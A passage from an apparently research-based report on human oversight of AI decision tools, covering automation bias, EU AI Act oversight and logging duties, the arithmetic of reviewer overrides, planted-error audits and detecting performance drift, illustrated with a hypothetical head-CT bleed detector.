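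After seeing the suggestions, the doctors corrected 85 of the 178 wrong answers for which GPT-5 was right. They replaced only one of 69 correct answers with a wrong one after seeing bad advice, but this probably overstates their resistance to it. The 69 is about a quarter of the AI group's cases, so it appears to include every correct first answer, even those GPT-5 agreed with. Doctors who were right probably faced a wrong suggestion in far fewer cases.

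The AI group's first answers were also 12 points less accurate than the first answers of the group without AI. Chance or differences between the groups could explain this, but the doctors may also have put less effort into an answer they knew they could revise. If so, a compulsory first answer can become a formality. The trial did not vary the order, so it can't show whether seeing GPT-5's answer first would have worked better.

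### When is a check worth the effort?

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain their results by supposing that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. To make this more exact, let *p* be the chance that the tool is wrong and *V* the number of seconds that catching one error is worth to the user. A check is worth making if it takes less than *pV* seconds.

Suppose the tool is wrong 20% of the time and catching an error is worth 100 seconds. The user will then spend up to 20 seconds on a check. With invented times for the mazes, the results look like this:

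| Way of checking | Time | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Solve a small maze | 5 seconds | Checks, with or without an explanation |
| Solve a large maze | 90 seconds | Accepts the AI's answer |
| Follow a highlighted path in a large maze | 10 seconds | Checks |
| Follow a written path in a large maze | 60 seconds | Accepts the AI's answer |

An explanation therefore changes what the user does only if checking it takes less time than the limit and redoing the task takes more. The limit also falls as the tool makes fewer errors. At an error rate of 2%, the same user would spend only two seconds on a check.

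Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. They sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation allowed this. In all five where it did, people and AI together did better than either alone. Of the other 24, 21 showed no such benefit. The remaining three did, but showing people the AI's answer and confidence was enough to produce it without an explanation.

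The split is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, after the results had been published. A yes-or-no classification would also fail to explain the written maze paths, which anyone can verify with enough patience. Fok and Weld do treat verifiability as a matter of degree, and the effort required to check an explanation is a good measure of it.

The beer reviews fit this account. People took about 17 seconds to read and judge a review, and they had to read it anyway to check the AI's answer, because a few highlighted compliments can't show whether the writer turns critical in the last line. The logic questions took about a minute each, and an argument for one option doesn't rule out the others.

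An explanation that doesn't make the answer easier to check can be worse than no explanation. In two of the tasks that Bansal and colleagues used, people accepted more wrong answers when they were given explanations, apparently because they took the presence of reasons as a sign that the answer was right.

The meal experiment is harder to fit. The AI erred by missing the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised. Anyone could have compared the list with the photograph in seconds and noticed that, say, the rice was missing. Yet people who saw the AI's suggestions immediately chose correctly on only 8% of the questions it got wrong. An easy check is not enough if the user doesn't know where to look. Forcing steps may have helped because people who had already noticed the rice could see that it was missing from the AI's list.

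The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that, in medicine, people defer more to an AI as its output becomes harder to verify independently.

### Confidence figures and links to sources

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2020 medical study by Tschandl and colleagues in which AI advice with confidence scores led to more accurate diagnoses than advice without them. Other experiments provide weaker evidence for showing confidence. Bansal and colleagues showed it in every AI condition, so their results can't separate the effect of confidence from the effect of the answer. Buçinca and colleagues added a confidence figure to uncertain suggestions in one condition and found no significant difference from showing the explanation alone.

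People use confidence scores to decide when to trust an AI. Of the 90 participants who told Bansal and colleagues that they had used the AI's confidence, 27% described a cut-off, usually between 80% and 100%, below which they tended to distrust the AI. This habit is reasonable if the score is calibrated, but a miscalibrated score will mislead these users most.

For tools that answer questions, the passage that supports the answer serves the same purpose as a highlighted path. According to Fok and Weld, answering factual questions from trusted sources is one of the rare cases in which an explanation lets people check the result. If a permit assistant quotes the sentence that sets a fee, a shop owner can check the fee in seconds. If it only links to a 40-page document, she has to find the sentence herself, which few people will do. The passage must include any exceptions, because omitting them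 will make a wrong answer look better supported.

According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), earlier research found that clickable sources affect how much people trust an AI, and language models have fabricated sources. A link makes overreliance worse if it increases people's trust but they don't open it. Jake Moffatt relied on Air Canada's chatbot even though its reply linked to the correct rule.

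### Two screens for the CT tool

Suppose one version of a head-scan tool like the one Gaube and colleagues describe shows only "Bleed, 94%". A second version outlines the suspected bleed and adds two notes: "In this department, 36 of the last 100 scans with this score showed a bleed" and "Less reliable after surgery or if the patient moved".

Both figures can be correct. Suppose the provider calibrated the score on a test set in which 64% of scans showed bleeding, about the same share as in the test of Scaida BrainCT-ICH. In that set, a score of 94% means odds of about 15.7 to 1 that the scan shows a bleed. Dividing by the set's starting odds of 1.77 to 1 gives 8.9, the factor by which the score should multiply the odds in any setting. In an emergency department where 6% of scans show a bleed, the starting odds are 0.064 to 1, so the score raises them to 0.57 to 1, a probability of about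 36%. On wards where 30% of scans show a bleed, the same score means a probability of 79%.

This calculation assumes that only the base rate differs between the settings. Counting the hospital's own alerts avoids that assumption, but a count of 36 in 100 is still rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about 27% to 46%.

| Element of the second screen | How it could help | Experimental support |
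|---|---|---|
| Outline of the suspected bleed | The radiologist can check one place first | Indirect, from mazes and from X-rays with correct advice |
| Meaning of the score in this hospital | She can judge how much weight the alert deserves | Some for showing confidence, but not for a local figure |
| Known blind spots | She knows which scans need more care | Little; reviewers have asked for this kind of information |

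An outline on the image has the best support. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians were most accurate when advice labelled as coming from an AI included a mark on the image. Those who were not experts in the task benefited most. But all the advice was correct, so we can't tell from this study whether marks help physicians reject a false alarm. In the earlier *Do as AI say*, inaccurate advice made physicians' diagnoses worse whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a person.

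It also matters whether the tool outlines the suspected bleed or shows a heat map of the pixels that most influenced the score. A radiologist can confirm or reject an outlined bleed by looking at the scan. The heat map is about the model, not the patient, and she may be unable to tell whether it shows a good reason for the score. Fok and Weld list two studies of such maps for classifying images, and neither found that the maps helped people and AI together do better than either alone.

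The outline can expose a false alarm, but it can't help with a missed bleed because an unflagged scan has no outline. Even on a flagged scan, it might draw attention away from a second bleed elsewhere. Radiologists must still read every patient's scan in full, and the outline won't shorten that reading, so its main use is in deciding which scan to read first.

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents who changed their rating of a mammogram after seeing the AI's output gave a fairly even mix of reasons. Some had overlooked a finding that the AI highlighted, and others trusted the AI more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI.

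*AI, Take the Wheel* cites Vasconcelos and colleagues as evidence that people benefit from seeing where an AI might fail. In their study, highlighted paths exposed the error in each maze, but a note about a blind spot such as recent surgery applies to a whole class of scans. The radiologist learns when to be careful but not what is wrong. To limit clutter, the tool could display the note only when the scan's record mentions recent surgery.

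Asking for the radiologist's own judgement first is difficult with a triage tool, because moving a scan up the queue already reveals that the tool suspects a bleed. The tool could still hide its outline of the suspected bleed until she has looked through the images once. That would protect her first impression, but she couldn't use the outline to check the result quickly, so showing it immediately is probably better for urgent scans.

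### Time, annoyance and workarounds

Participants in the meal experiment rated the forcing steps as more complex than immediate suggestions, at 2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale. When the AI was wrong, they performed best with the designs they trusted and liked least. Buçinca and colleagues expect users to resist such designs. A team that chooses its interface by user satisfaction may therefore pick the one with which users catch the fewest errors.

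Some users will also find a way around the extra work. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, 6 of the 43 physicians who had to answer before seeing the AI did not always follow the procedure, even in a supervised one-hour session. For instance, some pasted in the case without their own answers. Nobody in the AI-first group departed from the instructions. Among physicians who followed the procedure, answering first took 723 seconds per case, compared with 631 for the AI-first group.

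In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), four groups of three people had 20 minutes to check 82 AI-graded test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier concentrating on borderline cases or on the kinds of answers the AI tended to grade badly, and they asked for more insight into its abilities and decisions.

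A tool can apply the same idea by adding friction only where it is likely to help. Buçinca and colleagues similarly propose using forcing steps only in the small share of cases where they should improve the decision. A 30-second wait on each of 1,000 scans adds more than eight hours, but a wait on only the 50 least certain adds 25 minutes. Users would still get no pause on the errors the tool makes most confidently.

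Users also have less reason to check an answer if rejecting it takes longer than accepting it. Suppose catching an error saves the user 100 seconds. If accepting takes one click but rejecting requires a 30-second form, the saving falls to 70 seconds, and at an error rate of 20%, the longest worthwhile check falls from 20 seconds to 14. Reasons for rejection are useful to the people who monitor the tool, but a short list of options would collect most of them in much less time. None of the experiments above varied only the difference in effort between accepting and rejecting, so the size of its effect is uncertain.

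It is also unclear whether any of these gains last. The meal experiment took about 15 minutes, and the maze studies about 20. A radiologist who sees the same prompt thousands of times may learn to click through it, as people do with cookie notices, or she may learn which alerts to check again. A hospital can find out by comparing how often its radiologists reject false alarms in the first and sixth months.

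## Do human reviewers catch the tool's mistakes?

In experiments, human reviewers accept many of a tool's wrong answers. They also reject some of its right ones, so a review can add more errors than it removes. The EU AI Act nevertheless requires this kind of human check for high-risk systems.

### What the AI Act requires

The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page obliges providers to design high-risk systems so that the people who oversee them can do the following:

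- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware that they may rely on its output too much (automation bias)
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely, with a button or a similar procedure

Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Providers can build them into the system or specify them for deployers to carry out. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watchlist, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The law can waive this requirement for policing and border control.

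Article 14 of the AI Act calls for systems that people can oversee "effectively", but it sets no minimum share of errors they must catch. It also names automation bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, know of no earlier EU rule that names a cognitive bias. They point out that the article places the duty to address automation bias on the provider, who controls the interface and the instructions, while the deployer controls other causes, such as workload and training. They think the Act can plausibly be read as extending the duty to deployers, who must assign overseers with the necessary competence, training and support.

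Laux and Ruschemeier also worry that providers will only tell users that automation bias exists. Such a notice probably achieves little. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites research in which the bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the system's output. Conversely, if a tool repeatedly warns that its results may be wrong, users may start to reject correct ones, which could harm the deployer and the people the deployer makes decisions about.

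### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, but an agency can get around this by adding a token human signature. Others tell officials to use their own discretion, or call for "meaningful" oversight. These rules protect people only if officials override the algorithm's incorrect outputs, and Green concludes from the research that officials can't do this reliably.

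Field evidence shows that reviewers both accept a tool's mistakes and make their own when they override it. Police in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged three times as many to be correct as actually were. American judges often departed from risk scores, typically to detain defendants whom the tool had recommended for release. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. By contrast, one evaluation found that staff using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps child services decide which families to investigate, overrode many of its errors.

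The judges' overrides are harder to assess than the police officers' checks of facial matches, which are either correct or not. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, and judges have to weigh factors that the score leaves out. The racial disparity is stronger evidence because it compares defendants with the same score, although they may still differ in other ways.

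Green argues that if reviewers can't catch errors, a rule requiring human review makes a faulty tool look safe and shifts the blame from the officials who chose it to frontline staff. He discusses *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, in which the state's supreme court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a score for the risk of rearrest, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that the score is useful only if it changes some sentences, in which case its errors can affect them too.

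He would require the agency, before it adopts a tool, to justify the choice in writing, provide evidence that the planned human oversight works, and get approval after a public review. If officials would trust an algorithm only with frequent overrides, he thinks they should improve it or stop using it.

### How many wrong overrides are too many?

Suppose a tool errs in 400 of 10,000 cases. Reviewers catch 60% of the errors but wrongly override 3% of the correct outputs.

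| | Cases | What reviewers do | Errors afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool wrong | 400 | Correct 240 | 160 |
| Tool right | 9,600 | Wrongly override 288 | 288 |
| Total | 10,000 | Override 528 | 448 |

The review raises the number of errors from 400 to 448. Reviewers correct 240 of the tool's 400 mistakes, but they also spoil 3% of its 9,600 correct outputs, which adds 288 errors. The review reduces errors only if reviewers spoil fewer than 240 correct outputs, or 2.5%.

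More generally, let *e* be the tool's error rate, *c* the share of errors that reviewers correct and *w* the share of correct outputs that they wrongly override. Review reduces errors when

*w* < *c* × *e* / (1 − *e*)

Human review is less likely to reduce total errors when the tool is more accurate. If the tool errs in only 1% of cases and reviewers catch 60% of those errors, review helps only if they wrongly change fewer than about 0.6% of correct outputs. A hospital that upgrades its tool but keeps the same review procedure could therefore end up with reviewers introducing more errors than they fix.

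The formula counts all errors equally, but some are often more serious than others. If the 240 corrected errors were missed bleeds and the 288 new ones were false alarms, most hospitals would accept the higher total.

Reviewing fewer cases can also help. Suppose 300 of the 400 errors fall among the 2,000 cases in which the tool is least confident, and reviewers check only those. At the same rates, they correct 180 errors and spoil 51 correct outputs, leaving 271 errors. As with any deferral, this works only if the confidence score is informative.

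### Radiologists who receive wrong suggestions

A catch rate of 60% may be optimistic. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested how wrong suggestions affect radiologists. According to Sánchez, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms, to establish the system's credibility, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

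| Readers' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced readers got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. But the researchers made up the suggestions, and an error rate of 12 in 40 is high for a real product. Diagnostic Imaging notes that the study did not compare these results with readings done without AI. The gap between the columns therefore reflects both the harm from wrong suggestions and the help from right ones.

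AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed a cancer. Eye tracking showed that readers also spent less time looking at these cases. A bleeding detector could likewise lead radiologists to read unflagged scans less carefully.

False alarms also mislead people, but perhaps not experts. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. Inexperienced readers rated scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 when the AI raised a false alarm on the same scans. The figure fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. With only 30 readings per group, the lack of effect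 on the experts could be luck.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a larger simulation with 223 health professionals. Correct advice raised their chance of a right decision tenfold (presumably the odds, since the probability could hardly rise that much). When the advice was wrong, they were significantly less accurate than with no advice.

### Are people and the tool better together?

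Gaube and colleagues describe three ways in which human oversight can reduce harm, each more demanding than the last. A person can take over when the tool fails, find and correct its errors, or use it well enough that the two together perform better than either alone. Many buyers assume they are getting the third kind of oversight.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but worse by 0.23 than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

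The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made results 0.54 worse than leaving the AI alone. One research team had used the same experimental design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
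| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, a reviewer needs to be able to do the job well without the tool, which is a difficult requirement for an organisation that bought the tool because it was better than its staff.

Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. A newer review by the same team, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI and found the same pattern across 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Combinations did better when people and the AI divided the work, for example by handling different parts of a task, although the analysis can't establish that the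 division caused the improvement.

The comparison with the better performer uses only the 171 results that include a test of the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage. These limits are reasons for caution about the exact figures, but it is reassuring that two almost entirely different sets of studies agree.

Medical trials have found the same gap. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Median scores did not differ significantly between physicians with a language model (76%) and those without (74%). The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. In the more recent trial on kidney cases, doctors who saw GPT-5's suggestions remained well behind GPT-5 alone.

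These experiments don't settle whether to keep a reviewer, because they measured average performance, and oversight is meant to reduce harm. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy but stops one disastrous error could be worth having. An organisation that makes this argument should be able to name the errors it expects the reviewer to stop, and should check that she stops them.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

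Green treats reviewers' poor record as a reason to stop relying on them. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, see mixed evidence, including cases where operators did find automated systems' errors. They propose four conditions that a person must meet to reduce risk. The last column gives examples for the head-scan tool.

| Condition | Meaning | How a radiologist could lack it |
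|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can change the outcome | Her correction arrives after the emergency team has acted |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the risk and how to reduce it | Nobody has told her that the tool is unreliable after surgery |
| Self-control | She can choose an action and carry it out | She is too tired to concentrate |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk | Her bonus depends on how many scans she reads |

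According to Sterz and colleagues, someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome, so they summarize effective oversight as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. This partly answers Green's worry about blame. If a radiologist misses an error because the hospital gives her only ten seconds per scan, she lacked the means to oversee the tool, and the responsibility lies largely with the people who set the schedule.

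*Don't blame me* (2026) tested how responsible overseers feel, in an experiment that involved a drone crash. Participants without a meaningful choice felt that they knew less about the situation and had less to do with the crash than those who had one. This finding doesn't show whether such people also catch fewer errors.

Article 14 addresses some of these conditions better than others. Its items on understanding and interpretation concern epistemic access, and those on overriding and stopping concern causal power. Awareness of automation bias may help with self-control. None of the five items addresses reviewers' intentions, which depend mostly on the targets and pay that the deployer sets. Designers also have some influence, since Faas and colleagues suggest that more satisfying oversight work could make good intentions more likely.

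The conditions are more useful for finding out why a reviewer fails than for predicting whether she will succeed. Sterz and colleagues say that an overseer knows enough if she knows what she needs to achieve her objectives. An organisation can establish this only by watching her try, so Green's demand for evidence still applies.

### Keeping the overseer's attention

Self-control is the hardest condition to meet when a tool is nearly always right. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles. If the job is so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders, the oversight fails no matter how good the stop button is. Gaube and colleagues add that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring, and that productivity targets can reward them for accepting outputs quickly.

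Carmakers have the most experience with technical controls on attention. A car with partial automation steers and controls its own speed, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. Driver monitoring checks whether she is ready to take over. A sensor in the steering column can detect the small forces from her hands, and a camera can track her head and eyes. If she looks away for too long, the car shows a warning, then sounds an alarm, and may then slow down or lock the feature off for the rest of the trip.

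In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States after the road-safety regulator, NHTSA, concluded that the controls in Tesla's Autopilot feature might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. Tesla sent out a software update that added alerts and checks. In April 2024, after further crashes, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the update was adequate.

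The method of detection matters because drivers can pass a weak check without paying attention. A hand resting on the wheel, or even a weight attached to it, can produce the force that a steering sensor is designed to detect. A camera is harder to fool, but it can't show whether a driver who is looking at the road is thinking about it.

Software for reviewers can collect similar signals, such as how long a radiologist had a scan open and whether she scrolled through all the images. Eye-tracking results from mammography suggest that such signals are informative, because readers looked less at the cancers that the AI had missed. Laux and Ruschemeier also mention that experts could check the time stamps of decisions for signs of inattention.

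A hospital could ask a radiologist to look again when she closes a scan before reaching the last image. It should be more careful about setting a minimum reading time, since skilled readers are often fast and anyone can leave a scan open while doing something else. If the whole department falls below a plausible time per scan, the likely cause is workload, which more alerts won't fix.

### Losing the skill to check

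Reviewers may get worse at catching errors over time. Green cites Bainbridge's 1983 work on how automating parts of a task can make the remaining parts harder and cause people's skills to deteriorate. Trainees may never acquire the skill at all. Laux and Ruschemeier quote a warning in a European Parliament opinion on AI that people could miss opportunities to gain experience.

Most experiments on people and AI are too short to detect effects on learning or the retention of skills, and Vaccaro and colleagues state in their 2026 review that their estimates do not establish such effects. The good results for very experienced readers could also be misleading, because many of today's experts learned to read scans before AI tools were common.

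Even a moderate loss of skill would matter. If the reviewers in the worked example caught 40% of the errors instead of 60%, they would add more errors than they removed once they spoiled more than 1.7% of the correct outputs, rather than 2.5%.

A hospital can check whether its radiologists lose skill after it introduces an AI tool by having them read a set of scans without the tool beforehand and a comparable set each year afterwards. Staff changes could also alter the results, so it helps to follow the same individuals and, if possible, a department that doesn't use the tool. Regular sessions without the tool would also give radiologists practice, though they would take up some of the time the tool was supposed to save.

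### Testing whether oversight works

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two kinds of test. The first is a checklist, which an auditor can use to confirm that the tool has a stop button and that staff have had training. This is easy, but a team could pass without ever catching an error. The second is to observe whether overseers find bad outputs and override them correctly. That takes research skills and time, the results may not apply elsewhere, and it is unclear how often to repeat the test as software and staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for instance by adding an empirical test when the checklist result is unclear.

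**Planted errors** are the most direct way to measure how often reviewers catch mistakes. AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, recommends in a non-binding guide that providers include a "forced error" mode, which deliberately produces some wrong outputs. In one of its examples, a system proposes an unsuitable dose of insulin, and the doctor has to notice the error, mark it and enter the right dose. AESIA restricts the mode to test environments because planting errors during real use could lead to actual mistakes.

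Reviewers who know they are being tested probably look more carefully than usual, so their catch rate is likely to be higher on the test than in routine work. A small test is also imprecise. If a radiologist catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for her catch rate runs from about 39% to 78%.

The test also needs many correct outputs, or reviewers who reject everything will score well. Even 1,000 may be too few to measure the rate of wrong overrides precisely enough. If reviewers wrongly override 30 of 1,000 correct outputs, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 2.1% to 4.3%. This range includes the 2.5% limit from the worked example, so the test couldn't settle whether the review helps.

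**Override rates** are much easier to collect. AESIA advises that the system record both what it proposed and what the person finally did. But a low rate may mean that the tool is excellent, that reviewers are approving everything, or that they find it too much work to object.

The override rate also doesn't measure how many overrides were correct. For example, two clinics might use the same tool on 10,000 cases each. The tool makes 400 errors at each clinic, and reviewers at both override 2% of its outputs. At the first clinic, 190 of the 200 overrides are correct, and the total number of errors falls to 220. At the second, only 60 are correct, and the total rises to 480.

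A high override rate is also a poor target. According to Green, some European and British guidance treats a decision as solely automated if the reviewer agrees with the algorithm too often. Officials could meet that standard by overriding more outputs at random. The rate is more useful as a sign that something may need checking, for example when one radiologist overrides the tool ten times as often as her colleagues or when the rate drops suddenly after an update.

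**Outcome audits** compare final decisions with the correct answers. The hospital draws a random sample of cases, including those where reviewers accepted the tool's output. Senior radiologists then determine the correct answer for each case without seeing the tool's result or the first reader's. The hospital can then count how many of the tool's errors reviewers caught or missed, and how many errors they introduced. The sample has to be large because errors are rare. At a 4% error rate, 500 cases would contain only about 20 of the tool's errors, so planted errors remain useful.

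In some fields, there is no agreed correct answer against which to check reviewers' decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring tool that invites four of ten male candidates and three of ten female candidates to an interview. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, below the 80% minimum the tool's provider set as its fairness test. The employer may still judge the selection fair, and an auditor could not then simply count the reviewer's approval as a missed error.

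It is also hard to prove that automation bias caused a particular mistake. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, an experiment with residents in breast imaging, counted an answer as automation bias whenever it matched the AI's incorrect suggestion. In a single case, the resident might have made the same mistake without the AI. Laux and Ruschemeier make this point about court cases, where the dispute may concern only one decision. They expect courts will have to rely on experts who examine the conditions of the review, which makes good records important.

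### The European standard

Providers may get more precise instructions from EN 18229-1, a European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), by VDE, the German association for electrical engineering, reported on 18 February 2026 that the standard was still under development. VDE expects it to cover technical measures, deployers' duties and the links between oversight and risk management. It should also specify what the instructions for use must say about the competence overseers need.

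EN 18229-1 is intended to become a harmonised standard under the AI Act. Providers who follow a harmonised standard are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers, so the wording of EN 18229-1 will probably influence products more than Article 14 itself. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant. They expect small companies without a compliance department to find this uncertainty especially hard.

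Laux and Ruschemeier want the harmonised standards to cite the latest research on automation bias and to hold both providers and deployers accountable. If a standard required only training records and a stop button, a hospital would know little about whether its radiologists catch the tool's mistakes. If it required a test that mixed planted errors with correct outputs, the provider would have to report how many of each its users judged correctly.

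## How are failures found and corrected after release?

Suppose a hospital updates the software on one of its two CT scanners, scanner B, on 1 March. The new images are slightly smoother, and the bleeding detector begins to miss small bleeds on them. Two weeks later, the detector does not flag the scan of a 70-year-old man who has fallen. A radiologist reaches the scan in the ordinary queue three hours later and finds the bleed.

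At this point nobody knows that anything is wrong with the tool, because with a sensitivity of 87% it misses about 13 of every 100 bleeds even when it works normally. People have to record the miss, notice a pattern, find the cause, stop further harm and fix the problem. They also have to look for other patients whose bleeds the tool missed.

### What a log entry should contain

An investigator who opens the man's case in May needs to reconstruct what happened in March.

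| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Input reference | Scan 48213, scanner B | Find the images and run them again |
| Time and version | 15 March, 18:42; model 3.1; cut-off 0.50 | Reproduce the result and list all cases from the same version |
| Output | Score 0.41, no flag | See how close the tool came to flagging the scan |
| What the user saw | Scan in the ordinary queue, no mark | Distinguish a model error from a display error |
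| What the user did | Opened the scan at 21:40, reported a bleed | Measure the delay and the correction |
| Outcome | Second radiologist confirmed the bleed | Count the case as a miss |

Engineers tend to log what the software does but not what people do with it. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that records of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or from oversight that nobody carried out. It proposes also logging each oversight checkpoint, each attempt to repair a misunderstanding, and who was responsible for the final decision. The proposal seems sound, but its only examples are an invented hiring process and the Air Canada case.

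*ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao et al., 2026) classifies the ways logging falls short of the AI Act. Some systems leave out whole kinds of event or required fields, and some delete logs too early. Others rely on manual or sampled records, or don't link entries to the version of the system that produced them. Without that link, the hospital couldn't tell whether the misses began with the scanner update or with a new model. The paper's list of fields covers the system, time, input, output, operator and risk flags, but not the outcome, which the hospital usually has to add later by matching the log with final reports.

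### Legal duties and privacy

*Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. The article specifies what to record only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. The duty applies from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

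Article 19 requires providers to keep any logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. If the tool runs on the provider's servers, the hospital may not control any logs, so its contract should guarantee access to them. Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system according to its instructions. If they have reason to think it presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

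Detailed logs conflict with EU data protection law, which requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. Copying every scan into the log would let investigators rerun any case, but it would also create a second store of health records that someone could steal or misuse. The log can instead refer to the scan in the hospital's archive. A permit assistant has no such archive, so its log must hold the user's question, which may include a shop owner's name and debts. The city can remove names and restrict access, though it will probably miss some personal details.

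Keeping logs for six months can also be too short. The MASAI trial counted cancers that doctors diagnosed up to two years after screening, and a provider that had deleted its logs after six months would be unable to check those women's scores. One compromise is to delete the detailed record early but keep a coded case number, the score and the tool's version until the outcome is known.

Logs record what staff do as well as what the tool does. If a radiologist thinks her manager will rank her against her colleagues by how long she keeps scans open, she has a reason to leave them open longer, which would make the log less useful for safety.

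### What changes in inputs and outputs reveal

Information about inputs arrives first. A program that measures image noise could detect a change on scanner B within hours of the update. A change in outputs, such as a fall in the share of scans flagged, takes longer to distinguish from ordinary variation. Outcomes are known last, after days for a bleed and months or years for a loan.

Early signs of failure are hard to interpret. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from a sepsis model made by Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software. Within about three weeks of the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases, the share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which could explain the higher share. But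 the total number of alerts also rose by 43%, although there were 35% fewer patients. The study did not measure accuracy, so the extra alerts may have been right or wrong. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported that there were too many.

A clear change in a tool's inputs may not explain a decline in its performance. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) analysed 27.8 million observations to study a score that estimates a US veteran's risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days. Among veterans in the top tenth of scores, the share who were admitted or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3% over four years, and there were about 18,000 more false positives. Nineteen inputs, including telehealth use and blood pressure, had shifted markedly, but retraining the model without them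 did not reduce the drift.

Most of that fall seems to come from a drop in the base rate, the share of all veterans who were admitted or died, which went from 3.8% to 3.0% over the same period. If the score had kept its original sensitivity and false-positive rate, this drop alone would have reduced the 18.3% to about 15%. A tool that always flags the top tenth will raise more false alarms when fewer people fall ill. The VA could flag fewer people in such a year, but retraining the model might achieve little.

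### How long it takes to confirm a rise in errors

The surest method is to check a random sample of cases against the correct answer, but it is slow. Suppose a tool's normal error rate is 4%, and the hospital wants to detect a rise to 6%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. If *p*₀ is the normal rate and *p*₁ the higher one, the number of cases it needs is approximately

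*n* = [1.96 √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

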